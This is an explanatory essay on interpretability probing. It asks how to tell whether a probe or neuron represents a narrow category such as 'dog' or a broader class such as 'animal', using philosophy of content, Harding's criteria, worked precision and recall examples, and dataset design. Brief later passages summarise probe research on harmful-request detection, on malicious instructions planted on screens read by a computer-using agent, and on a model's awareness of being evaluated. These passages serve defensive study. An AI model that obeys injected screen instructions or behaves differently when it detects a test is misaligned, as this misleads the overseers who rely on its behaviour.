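# When a probe finds a feature: testing claims about a narrow category and its broader class

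## What does it mean to say that a probe has found a feature?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a neural network's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict the tense of a verb, or whether a sentence is about a dog, from the numbers inside a language model as it processes the sentence. When the predictions are accurate, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property, or that they have found a feature. Probing is a standard method in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's promise and shortcomings.

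Many narrow categories belong to a broader class, which makes it hard to name what a probe has found. Every dog is an animal, so something inside a model that responds only to dogs also responds only to animals, and something that responds to all animals also responds to every dog. Each could be mistaken for the other, and a probe's accuracy does not by itself show which one it has found.

### Training and scoring a probe

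A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Image models work similarly on patches of a picture. Neuroscientists had already run pattern classifiers on brain scans to decode what information a brain represents at a given moment. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares that work with the study of artificial networks and notes that researchers have a large advantage with the latter because they can read every artificial neuron exactly.

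Take the activations for one token at one layer as a vector *h* with *d* entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero:

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b* > 0

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records *h* for each, and adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training. The simplest way to score a whole text is to compute the weighted sum for each token and take the mean, as the baseline linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does. That paper credits linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu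 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, cites probing studies of language from 2015.

*Understanding Large Language Models* also describes a typical result. Researchers gave true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart using pre-processed activations from layer 12. The classifier correctly labelled about 94 per cent of the test statements, all of which were unambiguously true or false. The researchers infer that the model has extracted information about truth by its early to middle layers, but the result shows only that a linear classifier can separate those statements at layer 12.

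Accuracy is a poor guide when the label is rare. If one text in ten is about dogs, a classifier that answers "no" every time is right about 90 per cent of them. Researchers therefore often report two other figures. Write TP for the correct "yes" answers, FP for the wrong ones, and FN for the cases where the right answer was "yes" and the probe answered "no". Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN).

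A dog probe's precision is the share of the texts it flags that are dog texts, and its recall is the share of dog texts that it flags.

### Units and sparse autoencoders

Precision and recall also apply to a unit, meaning anything inside a model that gives one number per input, such as a single neuron or the direction in activation space that a probe's weights pick out. A unit fires on an input when its number passes a chosen threshold. Its precision is the share of the inputs it fires on that fall under the label, and its recall is the share of the inputs under the label that it fires on. Raising the threshold usually raises precision, and it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

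In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) linked probes to individual neurons by letting each probe use at most *k* of them. When *k* is 1, training a probe means searching for the one neuron that best predicts the label. They ran such searches for over 100 properties in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used precision and recall as clues to how broad a property each neuron responds to. If a neuron has high precision but low recall for French text, it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. A neuron with low precision and high recall may respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things.

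Neurons that respond to unrelated things are common enough to have a name, polysemantic, and they are a main reason for the use of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few units, called latents, drawn from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the vector *h* into a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by that entry. In the standard version, training minimises

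‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody supplies labels during this training. A person or an automated system looks afterwards at the inputs on which a latent is most active and writes a description of what they have in common. With a probe, the researcher chooses between "dog" and "animal" before training; with a latent, the choice comes at the end.

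### From a score to a feature claim

A feature claim states that a model, or a unit in it, represents a named property. Researchers define "feature" differently. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, while Barez and colleagues mean a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it. A probe score measures only prediction, so it supplies at most half of the evidence that Barez and colleagues' definition requires.

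Even as evidence of prediction, a probe's score needs a baseline, because a flexible enough classifier can fit labels that have nothing to do with the model. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built a simulation in which two hidden quantities fix every input, and compared trained networks with networks whose weights were left random. Once the random networks were about 100 features wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities from them almost perfectly, so a probe can score highly on a network that has learned nothing about the property being probed. The trained and random networks differed when the researchers reversed the prediction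 and estimated the features from the two quantities. At a width of 1,024, the quantities accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the random network's features, against more than 99 per cent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. A model may do poorly on this reverse test and still represent a property faithfully, if it devotes little of its activity to that property.

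*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim to have found a feature is well defined only when it names the model, the location within it, the property and the dataset. The survey also separates two questions that authors tend to conflate: whether a classifier can decode the property from the activations, and whether the model's later computation uses it. The choice of property can greatly affect the result. In one example from the survey, researchers probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent in the fourth of seven layers. Had they tried only the colours, they might have concluded that the model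 had no linear representation of the board.

In the Othello case, the probe scored higher with the better label. It is harder to tell whether a probe has found a narrow category or its broader class, because every example of the category also belongs to the class.

### Ways of being more specific

The philosophical terms for a narrow category and its broader class come from W. E. Johnson's *Logic, Part I* (1921). Johnson called colour and shape determinables, and red and circular determinates under them. To be red is to be coloured in a specific way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains that the terms are relative, since red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet. The labels used in probing are relative too. "Dog" is narrow compared with "animal" and broad compared with "poodle", so a finding can be too broad or too narrow only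 relative to a rival label.

Levels are also easier to mix up than they look. John Searle proposed in 1959 that two determinates of a determinable are on the same level if neither is a more specific case of the other. The Encyclopedia points out that red and buttercup pass this test, even though buttercup is a shade of yellow and so belongs one level below red. A researcher who compares poodles with cats mixes levels in the same way, because poodles are a kind of dog.

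In all these pairs, whatever has the narrow property must have the broad one, but something could have the broad property without the narrow one. Stephen Yablo stated this one-way entailment in 1992 as a condition on determination. He recognised that it is too weak to define determination, because conjunctions satisfy it too. At least three different relations between a narrow label and a broad one meet the condition, and any of them can arise in a probing study.

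One is a specific shade under a colour, such as scarlet under red. Scarlet is not red with a separate property added. Replacing "red" with "scarlet" makes a description more exact without making it longer, which Johnson contrasted with adding a "foreign" adjective. Determinates on one level also typically exclude one another, so a surface cannot be red and blue all over at the same time. They can resemble one another more or less closely, as red is closer to orange than to yellow.

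A conjunction, by contrast, combines parts that each occur without the other, as "female athlete" combines "female" and "athlete". Traditional logic treats a species this way, as a genus plus a separable mark, so "rational animal" adds "rational" to "animal". A model could in principle hold the two parts in separate places and have no single unit for the combination. A conjunction also has more than one broader class above it. Leibniz noticed that nothing in a conjunction fixes which part is the genus and which the added mark, so a report could label a unit that fires on female athletes as either "athlete" or "female". French nouns are an example of a conjunction from actual probing work. Gurnee and colleagues warn that averaging activations over a whole passage of French cannot show whether a neuron responds to the nouns or to the verbs.

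Other classes may be only a union of kinds. Suppose that "pet" in some dataset means "dog or cat". Each kind entails the class, but the class need not correspond to anything the kinds share beyond membership. Searle's example was "yellow or angry", which yellow entails even though yellow is not a determinate of it. A probe for "pet" could succeed by adding a dog signal and a cat signal, even if the model has no signal for pets as such.

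Philosophers dispute how deep these differences go. Some hold that a determinable is just a disjunction of its determinates, which would make colour a union after all, though one whose members resemble each other. Johnson thought that the mark a species adds was never wholly foreign to its genus. In his example from plant classification, the genus already includes "some number of seed leaves" as an open heading, and a species such as the dicotyledons fills it in with "two". Dog under animal is a textbook case of species and genus, but it also resembles a shade under a colour, because dogs, cats and fish exclude one another and no handy mark distinguishes dogs in the way "rational" was supposed to distinguish humans. Interpretability researchers don't need to settle the metaphysics to investigate whether a particular model has one signal for animals or a separate signal for each kind.

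### Two units and a thousand texts

An older edition of *Determinables and Determinates* describes two pigeons, Sophie, who pecks at anything red, and Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. Both peck at a scarlet card, so that response alone doesn't show whether a pigeon is responding to red or only to scarlet. A constructed example with the same structure makes the problem precise for units in a model.

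Suppose there are 1,000 texts, each on a single topic, and two units. Unit D fires on every text about dogs and on no others. Unit A does the same for texts about any animal, including dogs.

| Topic | Texts | Unit D | Unit A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | fires | fires |
| Cats | 100 | silent | fires |
| Birds | 100 | silent | fires |
| Fish | 100 | silent | fires |
| No animal | 600 | silent | silent |

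A researcher can mislabel these units in two ways. The first is to report D, the dog unit, as a unit for "animal". This mistake is easy to make because every text on which D fires is about an animal, so D has perfect precision for "animal" and falls short only in recall. Someone who used D to pick out texts about animals would miss 300 of the 400. The second mistake is to report A, the animal unit, as a unit for "dog" because it fires on every dog text. A search for dog texts using A would return the 100 wanted texts along with 300 about cats, birds and fish.

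## If a model's state carries "dog", does it also represent "animal"?

Reporting the dog unit D as a unit for "animal" seems plainly wrong, since D does not fire for cats, birds or fish. But there is an argument for doing so. Someone who observed only D would learn from its firing that the topic is an animal. If representing a property means carrying information about it, D represents "animal" just as much as it represents "dog".

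### How information passes from "dog" to "animal"

The argument rests on a definition of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1  and  P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* stands for what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes it certain.

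Dretske demanded certainty because a lower threshold would have odd results. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a text is about a dog (probability 0.91) and that it is in French (also 0.91), but not that it is a French text about a dog, because the probability of both may be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even though each link met the threshold. One objection is that nothing real reaches a probability of 1. Dretske replied that we always work out such probabilities with some background conditions held fixed. For example, we assume that the spring in a voltmeter is sound.

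If a unit either fires or stays silent, its precision for a label is the probability of that label when the unit fires. In the example of the thousand texts, D meets Dretske's condition for both "dog" and "animal", since each has probability 1 when D fires. The animal unit A meets it only for "animal", because the probability of "dog" when A fires is 100/400, or 0.25.

Dretske described the more general information as nested in the more specific. Whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. But the link between the two properties has to be lawful. If all the dog texts in a collection came from one website by accident, D would have perfect precision for "from that website" without carrying that information. The link between "dog" and "animal" is clearly lawful. Because of the clause about *k*, a receiver who already knows that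 a collection contains only animal texts can't learn from any unit that the topic is an animal.

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, also drew a distinction that separates D from A. In his special sense of "digital", a signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing, and in analog form otherwise. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information digitally. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows the cup's shape and roughly how much coffee there is. By this standard, D carries "dog" digitally and "animal" only in analog form, while A carries "animal" digitally. When D fires, it narrows 1,000 equally likely texts to 100, which gives about 3.3 bits of information. When A fires, it narrows them to 400, which gives about 1.3 bits.

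To show how information changes from one form to the other, Dretske imagined a speedometer that controls a set of tones. The speedometer registers any of 100 speeds, but the same tone sounds for every speed from 25 to 49 miles per hour. The tone therefore carries less information than the needle. The system has to lose this information to classify speeds, because classifying them means giving different speeds, such as 32 and 43 miles per hour, the same response.

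A layer of a language model is more like the needle. It carries many details of a text about a dog, so it carries both "dog" and "animal" in analog form. A probe takes in the whole vector and outputs one answer, so it is the probe that discards the other details. Its success shows that the information was available at that layer, but not that any part of the model reduces the details to "dog" or "animal" in the same way.

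### Why carrying information is not enough

If carrying information were enough for representing, D would also represent "living thing" and "physical object", since every dog is both. Dretske lists "not a circle" and "a circle or a square" among the information that the square signal carries. By the same reasoning, D would represent "not a fish" and "a dog or a teapot". Such claims would be true of every dog detector, so someone who already knows that a model has one would learn nothing more about it from them.

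Dretske accepted this result for information but rejected it for belief. A person can believe that something is F without believing that it is G, even if nothing could be F without being G. His example is a child learning the concept of water. Every sample the teacher approves contains oxygen atoms, so the samples alone don't show whether the child has learned "water" or "contains oxygen". Dretske proposed testing the child on rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. What the child has learned depends on which properties of the signal cause the response, and these need not include everything the signal carries information about.

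Cats, birds and fish test D in the same way that rust and air test the child. D does not fire on them, which is evidence against the claim that it represents "animal", even though every firing of D carries the information that the topic is an animal. The test is harder to interpret when a unit fires on some of the extra samples.

### The cat that sets off a dog unit

A unit might fire on nearly every text about dogs and occasionally on one about a cat. The same record of firings contains different mistakes depending on whether the unit represents "dog" or "animal". Firing on a cat is a mistake if the unit represents "dog" but correct if it represents "animal", in which case the mistakes are all the other texts about cats, birds and fish on which it did not fire.

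Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's head represents dogs because dogs cause it. A fox in poor light may cause it too. We want to say the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but on a causal theory the state could seemingly just as well represent "dog or fox", in which case the person has made no mistake.

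Many philosophers think representation requires the possibility of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a representation that covers all cats and nothing else. It can have that range only if applying it to a dog counts as misrepresentation. Information in Dretske's sense doesn't allow for such errors, because it cannot be false. If a unit sometimes fires on cats, the probability of a dog given its firing is below 1, so by the strict definition it never carries the information "dog", even when the text is about a dog.

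The problem is more serious for a broader class like "animal" than for "dog or fox". A researcher might reject "dog or fox" just because it looks contrived, but "animal" is an ordinary word that the researcher could easily have chosen as the label in the first place.

One proposed solution counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a person confuses foxes with dogs even in good light and at close range, the person's state may represent only the family Canidae, to which both belong. A similar rule for units would treat firing on a plainly written text about cats as evidence for a broader label, and firing on a garbled one as noise. But someone has to decide what counts as normal, and Fodor objected that the state might then represent "dog under normal conditions" instead of "dog".

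Another family of theories, called teleosemantics, ties what a state represents to its function, which may come from natural selection or, in some versions, from learning. On Dretske's learning-based account, a child who has learned "bird" and applies the word to an aeroplane is wrong because the state behind the word developed to encode the presence of birds. None of these solutions has won general agreement.

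Dretske's account fits a probe quite well. The researcher trains the probe on labelled examples to indicate dogs, and that function determines what its "yes" means. It does not determine what the activity inside a language model represents, because the model acquired that activity while learning to predict text, without being trained to identify dogs.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns requirements for representation that philosophers widely accept into experiments on language models. Harding splits a model at some point into an earlier part, which produces the activations there, and a later part, which turns them into an output. Her three criteria for the activations to represent a property are Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

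The activations meet the Information criterion if a researcher can train a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on unseen inputs falls below a chosen threshold. The loss sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the property *Z* and the activations *h*,

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

which is the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. Unlike Dretske's measure, this one also takes account of what a unit's silence reveals. In the thousand texts, it takes 0.97 bits on average to settle whether a text is about an animal, and D supplies only 0.14 of them. When D is silent, a third of the texts are still about animals. A supplies the same 0.14 bits about "dog", out of the 0.47 needed. A probe that could read only one of the units would therefore do poorly with the wrong label. A probe that reads a whole layer has much more to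 work with and may well succeed with both labels.

To test for Use, the researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers, which Harding calls the control condition. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Her example is a model that has to continue "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about whether the subject is singular moves both to 50 per cent, the model was using that information. A shift from "is" to "was" would not count, even if it made the output worse.

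To test for misrepresentation, the researcher finds an input that the model handles badly, moves the activations towards the true label, again without disturbing other properties, and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, moving its activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

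Applied to dogs and animals, the criteria ask for different results depending on which claim a researcher wants to make.

| Criterion | To claim "dog" | To claim "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe separates dogs from everything else, including other animals | A probe separates animals of every kind from everything else |
| Use | Making "dog" uncertain while "animal" stays fixed spoils answers about dogs, such as whether the creature barks | Making "animal" uncertain spoils answers about animals in general, such as whether the creature breathes, for cats as well as dogs |
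| Misrepresentation | Where the model has taken a cat for a dog, moving the state towards "not a dog" improves the answer | Where the model has taken a cat for something other than an animal, moving the state towards "animal" improves the answer |

The Use test best separates the claims because it is used to check which property the output depends on. Philosophers call this matching of cause to effect proportionality. The test works only if the researcher can change one property without changing the other, and Harding argues that a popular method doesn't guarantee this.

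### The trouble with nullspace projection

In iterative nullspace projection, a researcher trains a linear probe to detect a property, removes the information the probe uses from the activations, and trains a new probe on what is left. The researcher repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect the property. If the model's output then gets worse, the researcher concludes that the model was using the property.

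Harding objects that nothing prevents the procedure from changing other properties. Suppose the activations for a text are *h* = (2, 1), the dog probe has weights (1, 0), and the animal probe has weights (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the constants, both probes give a score of 2. Removing the component of *h* along the dog probe's weights leaves (0, 1), which lowers the dog score to 0 but also lowers the animal score to 0.8. The animal score would have stayed the same only if the two sets of weights were at right angles, and that cannot hold for every pair of properties once there are more properties than dimensions. Probes for "dog" and "animal" learn from overlapping sets of positive examples, so we should expect some overlap in their weights.

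If the output gets worse after such a projection, a researcher can't tell whether the model was relying on "dog" or on "animal". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objection by saying that the method doesn't distinguish the hypothesised content from a confounding one. Harding also notes that the method can leave behind information about the property, which a non-linear probe may still recover. She nevertheless thinks the method can provide coarse evidence that the model uses a property. She proposes instead adjusting the activations step by step to change one probe's answer, with a penalty whenever the other probes' answers change.

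Even a perfect tool could not make "animal" uncertain while leaving "dog" certain, because a probe can decode "animal" from any state that indicates a dog. An intervention could in principle do the opposite, making "dog" uncertain and leaving "animal" certain, so that the state indicated some animal or other. For correlated properties, Harding mentions running the experiment on inputs where one occurs without the other. Cats, birds and fish are animals but not dogs, but the full comparison would also need dogs that are not animals, and there are none.

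### Could the content be indeterminate?

Perhaps some states have no single correct label. Harding admits that her criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that a researcher can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Philosophers' standard example is the state that makes a frog snap at a passing fly, which might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving object. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and attributes to it much of the doubt about whether natural facts can explain content at all. Some philosophers accept the indeterminacy and argue that a theory of content can accommodate it.

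That reply has limited force for dogs and animals. The things a frog's signal might represent nearly always occur together in its surroundings, whereas a language model's training text often mentions cats and birds as well as dogs. Units D and A behave differently on 300 of the thousand texts, so we don't need to call their labels indeterminate. If dogs were the only animals in the test set, a researcher wouldn't know which label was right, but could find out with a better test set. Indeterminacy is more plausible for a unit that fires strongly on dogs, weakly on wolves and foxes, and hardly ever on fish. It is also plausible for a model whose training data included only one kind of thing from the broader class.

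Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct division into parts. A sparse autoencoder may produce a few coarse latents or many fine ones, depending on its settings, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one set. Williams and colleagues recommend judging each division by how well it helps people explain, predict and change the model's behaviour for the purpose at hand. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make labels interchangeable. A set with one latent for animals and a set with separate latents for dogs, cats, birds and fish might both be useful, but "animal" would still be the wrong label for the dog latent in the second set.

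Williams and colleagues also separate the two senses of "feature". Like philosophers, they call the component of the model the vehicle and the property of the input its content. In these terms, a dog probe's weights identify a possible vehicle, but it is still unclear whether its content is "dog" or "animal".

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's problem to the claim that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for convergence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Landau and Keren argue that these patterns can't determine what a state represents, just as they can't settle whether a state that a horse triggers in bad light represents dogs. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties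 grows as models get larger. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared. In a larger model, a researcher looking for an "animal" unit would likewise have more chances to find one that fits by accident.

Landau and Keren propose looking at a state's function, particularly how later parts of the model use it. They question whether it makes sense to assess what a state represents apart from any task, and Harding's criteria are also relative to a task. A single state could therefore support different claims in different settings. A model might need "dog" to predict the word "barked" but only "animal" to infer that the creature must eat. If what a state represents depends on how it is used, a feature claim has to name the task as well as the model, location, property and dataset that Lee and colleagues ask for.

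## What can the labels and the comparison examples show?

Researchers who claim that a probe has found a feature have to name the dataset, because a probe can only learn distinctions present in its examples. Training fits the probe's weights to pairs of activations and labels. If all the animals in a dataset are dogs, the labels "dog" and "animal" apply to the same examples, so training on either label gives the same probe. The results then give the researcher no basis for choosing between the two names.

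### Scoring the dog unit and the animal unit

Suppose a researcher has only 700 of the thousand texts from the earlier example, the 100 about dogs and the 600 that involve no animal. The dog unit D fires on all 100 dog texts and no others. So does the animal unit A, because the sample includes no other animals. Both units then have perfect precision and recall for both "dog" and "animal", and another 10,000 texts of the same two sorts wouldn't help tell them apart.

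The scores change when the researcher adds the 300 texts about cats, birds and fish.

| Unit | Label | Precision, 700 texts | Recall, 700 texts | Precision, 1,000 texts | Recall, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A | "dog" | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A | "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 300 extra texts are positive examples for the label "animal" that the smaller dataset lacked, but for the label "dog" they are near negatives, meaning inputs that lack the labelled property but resemble those that have it. A researcher who wants to defend "animal" needs different near negatives, such as texts about plants, because without them a unit for "living thing" would also score perfectly. In general, varied positive examples guard against a label that is too broad for the unit, and near negatives guard against one that is too narrow.

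The number of near negatives matters too. If only 10 of the 900 texts that aren't about dogs were about other animals, A would have a precision of 100/110, or 0.91, for "dog". Many researchers would accept that score.

### Politicians, people and politics

Gurnee and colleagues described this problem in language models early and in detail, using a probe for politicians as an example. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, the probe can't distinguish a signal for "politician" from one for anything political, which would also fire on "The Democratic Party". If the dataset instead contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, the probe can't distinguish "politician" from "person", because few random tokens refer to people.

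"Politician" behaves here like a conjunction of two broader classes, "person" and "political." Each dataset leaves open the possibility that the probe found one of these classes instead. A better dataset would include both the names of people outside politics and political text that names nobody. Gurnee and colleagues describe a general tension in choosing negative examples that separate the intended feature from everything correlated with it, and they offer no method that works in every case.

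The opposite mistake is to give a broad name to a narrow contrast. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a probe for "reasoning" trained on two collections of questions. The positive examples require linking facts, such as identifying the director of *Spirited Away* and then that director's earlier film about a young witch. The negative examples ask for a single fact, such as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed. The researchers apply a correction meant to remove dataset artefacts. But the examples include no proofs or plans, so they give no evidence that the model represents those the same way as two-step questions.

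### What happens when the negatives get nearer

Probes for harmful requests show how much the choice of negatives can matter. Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on a model's activations for English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. With easy negatives, which were ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset, AUROC was 1.000 in French and 0.977 in Amharic. With prompts from XSTest, a collection in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones, it was 0.993 in French but only 0.561 in Amharic. The easy test therefore gave nearly the same result in French, where the probes could distinguish harmful requests from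 similar harmless ones, as in Amharic, where they mostly could not. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on XSTest.

Poor machine translation may explain some of the drop in Amharic, which had the worst translations. It probably doesn't explain all of the pattern, because Telugu lost 0.208 and Vietnamese only 0.019, though their translations had similar measured quality. The paper also describes the hard set confusingly, at one point calling the prompts in the harmful class safe requests. But the result agrees with one that Balani and Panda cite from Schwarz (2026). When Schwarz matched harmful and harmless prompts for topic and wording, a probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.59 and 0.69.

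Constructing such pairs takes care. For *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), researchers used language models to generate pairs of requests that had the same topic and a similar form but asked for different actions, and then reviewed every pair by hand. Near negatives can also differ in what they rule out. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes separated harmful from harmless prompts on XSTest even though alarming words occurred in both. On OR-Bench, the same probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, so testing on XSTest alone would have made the probes look more reliable.

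Negatives can rule out a rival label only if they share the property it names. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe for malicious instructions on the screens that a computer-using AI agent reads. The probe separated attacks from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998, but barely separated harmless banners from clean screens, at 0.537. The banners matched the attacks in position and shape, but not in how much text they contained or how much they read like instructions. The scores therefore don't establish that the probe responds specifically to malicious instructions, and the paper acknowledges that it might still respond to any sufficiently conspicuous overlay.

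### Varying two properties separately

Researchers can sometimes build examples of all four combinations of the intended property and its rival. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had compared benchmark questions with users' messages, so the test prompts also had a distinctive format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova added users' messages rewritten in benchmark formats and the opening turns of a dialogue benchmark to stand in for conversational tests.

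A probe trained on the usual contrast labelled 98.8 per cent of the benchmark questions as evaluation, but it also gave that label to 94.5 per cent of the rewritten users' messages and to none of the conversational test prompts. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups, it mislabelled only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten messages and correctly labelled all the conversational test prompts. The second probe evidently doesn't rely on format alone. It might still rely on other differences between the source datasets, because the training and test prompts came from the same four groups. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the groups are only proxies for what they are supposed to represent.

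For a narrow category and its broader class, one of the four groups is always empty. Every dog is an animal, so a researcher can vary whether a text is about a dog while keeping the topic an animal, but not the reverse. Evidence for "animal" therefore has to come from texts about other kinds of animal.

### What a neuron's errors suggest

Even a well-designed dataset won't anticipate everything that a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues used precision and recall to decide which neurons needed a closer look. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a search for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall but low precision, which fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in phrases that modify a noun. A search for verbs in general found a neuron with high precision but low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive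 verbs or several other verb forms.

By the simple rule, the first neuron represents something broader than "passive verb" and the second something narrower than "verb". But neither neuron fits a standard grammatical category. The first also fires on words that aren't verbs, so changing its label from "passive verb" to "verb" would still be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a model divides up language in ways familiar to people.

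Low precision can also mislead because a neuron may respond to unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors", and all the neurons they found had higher recall than precision. The neurons fired on many unrelated phrases rather than representing a broader class of compound terms. This became obvious only when the researchers tested them on much more text. Inspecting the strongest activations was not enough either, since for one neuron, 16 of the top 20 examples in a search of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning "Schönhe".

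The wider text also changed the labels of neurons that had first seemed to respond to particular types of athlete. The probing dataset contained people's names, so a sport could appear in it only through an athlete's name. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, including its athletes. The supposed hockey-player neuron seemed to respond to Canada. The narrow dataset had therefore hidden two kinds of error. Most of the labels covered only part of a broader topic, and the hockey label named a group of people instead of a property that many of them presumably shared.

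### How a high score hid the wrong label

The clearest example is a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers. Its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), was above 0.95. But fewer than half of its activations in the text were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

A test can miss a neuron's response to section titles because they are rare among the tokens outside paper titles. Suppose a neuron fires on all 1,000 tokens in paper titles and on 1,500 tokens in section titles, and the collection contains a million tokens outside paper titles. If the researcher uses the 1,000 paper-title tokens as positives and samples 1,000 of the others as negatives, only one or two of the negatives are likely to come from section titles. The neuron's precision for paper titles will then be above 0.99 in the test, but it is 1,000/2,500, or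 0.4, in the whole collection.

The neuron resembles A, with "title" as the broader class and "paper title" as one kind of title. Random sampling could include near negatives, but they were too rare to affect the score. Gurnee and colleagues found the mistake by looking at raw counts instead of comparing proportions in the two classes. A researcher who already suspected the broader label could have included section titles on purpose.

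### One broad unit or several narrow ones

A model may have no single unit for a class. Suppose it has four units, one each for dogs, cats, birds and fish. The best single unit has a recall of only 0.25 for "animal" in the thousand texts, but a probe that can use all four identifies every animal text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this pattern, in which one neuron does poorly and a few together do well, has several possible explanations. The model may represent the class with several narrower units, as in this example. Or the class may be in superposition, which means that the model represents more features than it has dimensions and spreads each feature over neurons that also represent others.

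Three neurons that fire on the phrase "social security" are an example of superposition. Each also fires on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers recorded.

Co-activation, meaning which units fire on the same input, helps tell these cases apart. If "athlete" is a union of units for different sports, a footballer's name should activate only the football unit. In superposition, several neurons should fire together on each athlete. The method fails for conjunctions. A model might represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for living people, women and football, which would all fire together on every example. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person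 is alive. Near negatives can help, since a male footballer should activate the football neuron but not the one for women.

Unions may also become more common in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting online. A search for the best single "capitals" neuron would then do worse in the larger model, even though that model would distinguish more kinds of capitalized text.

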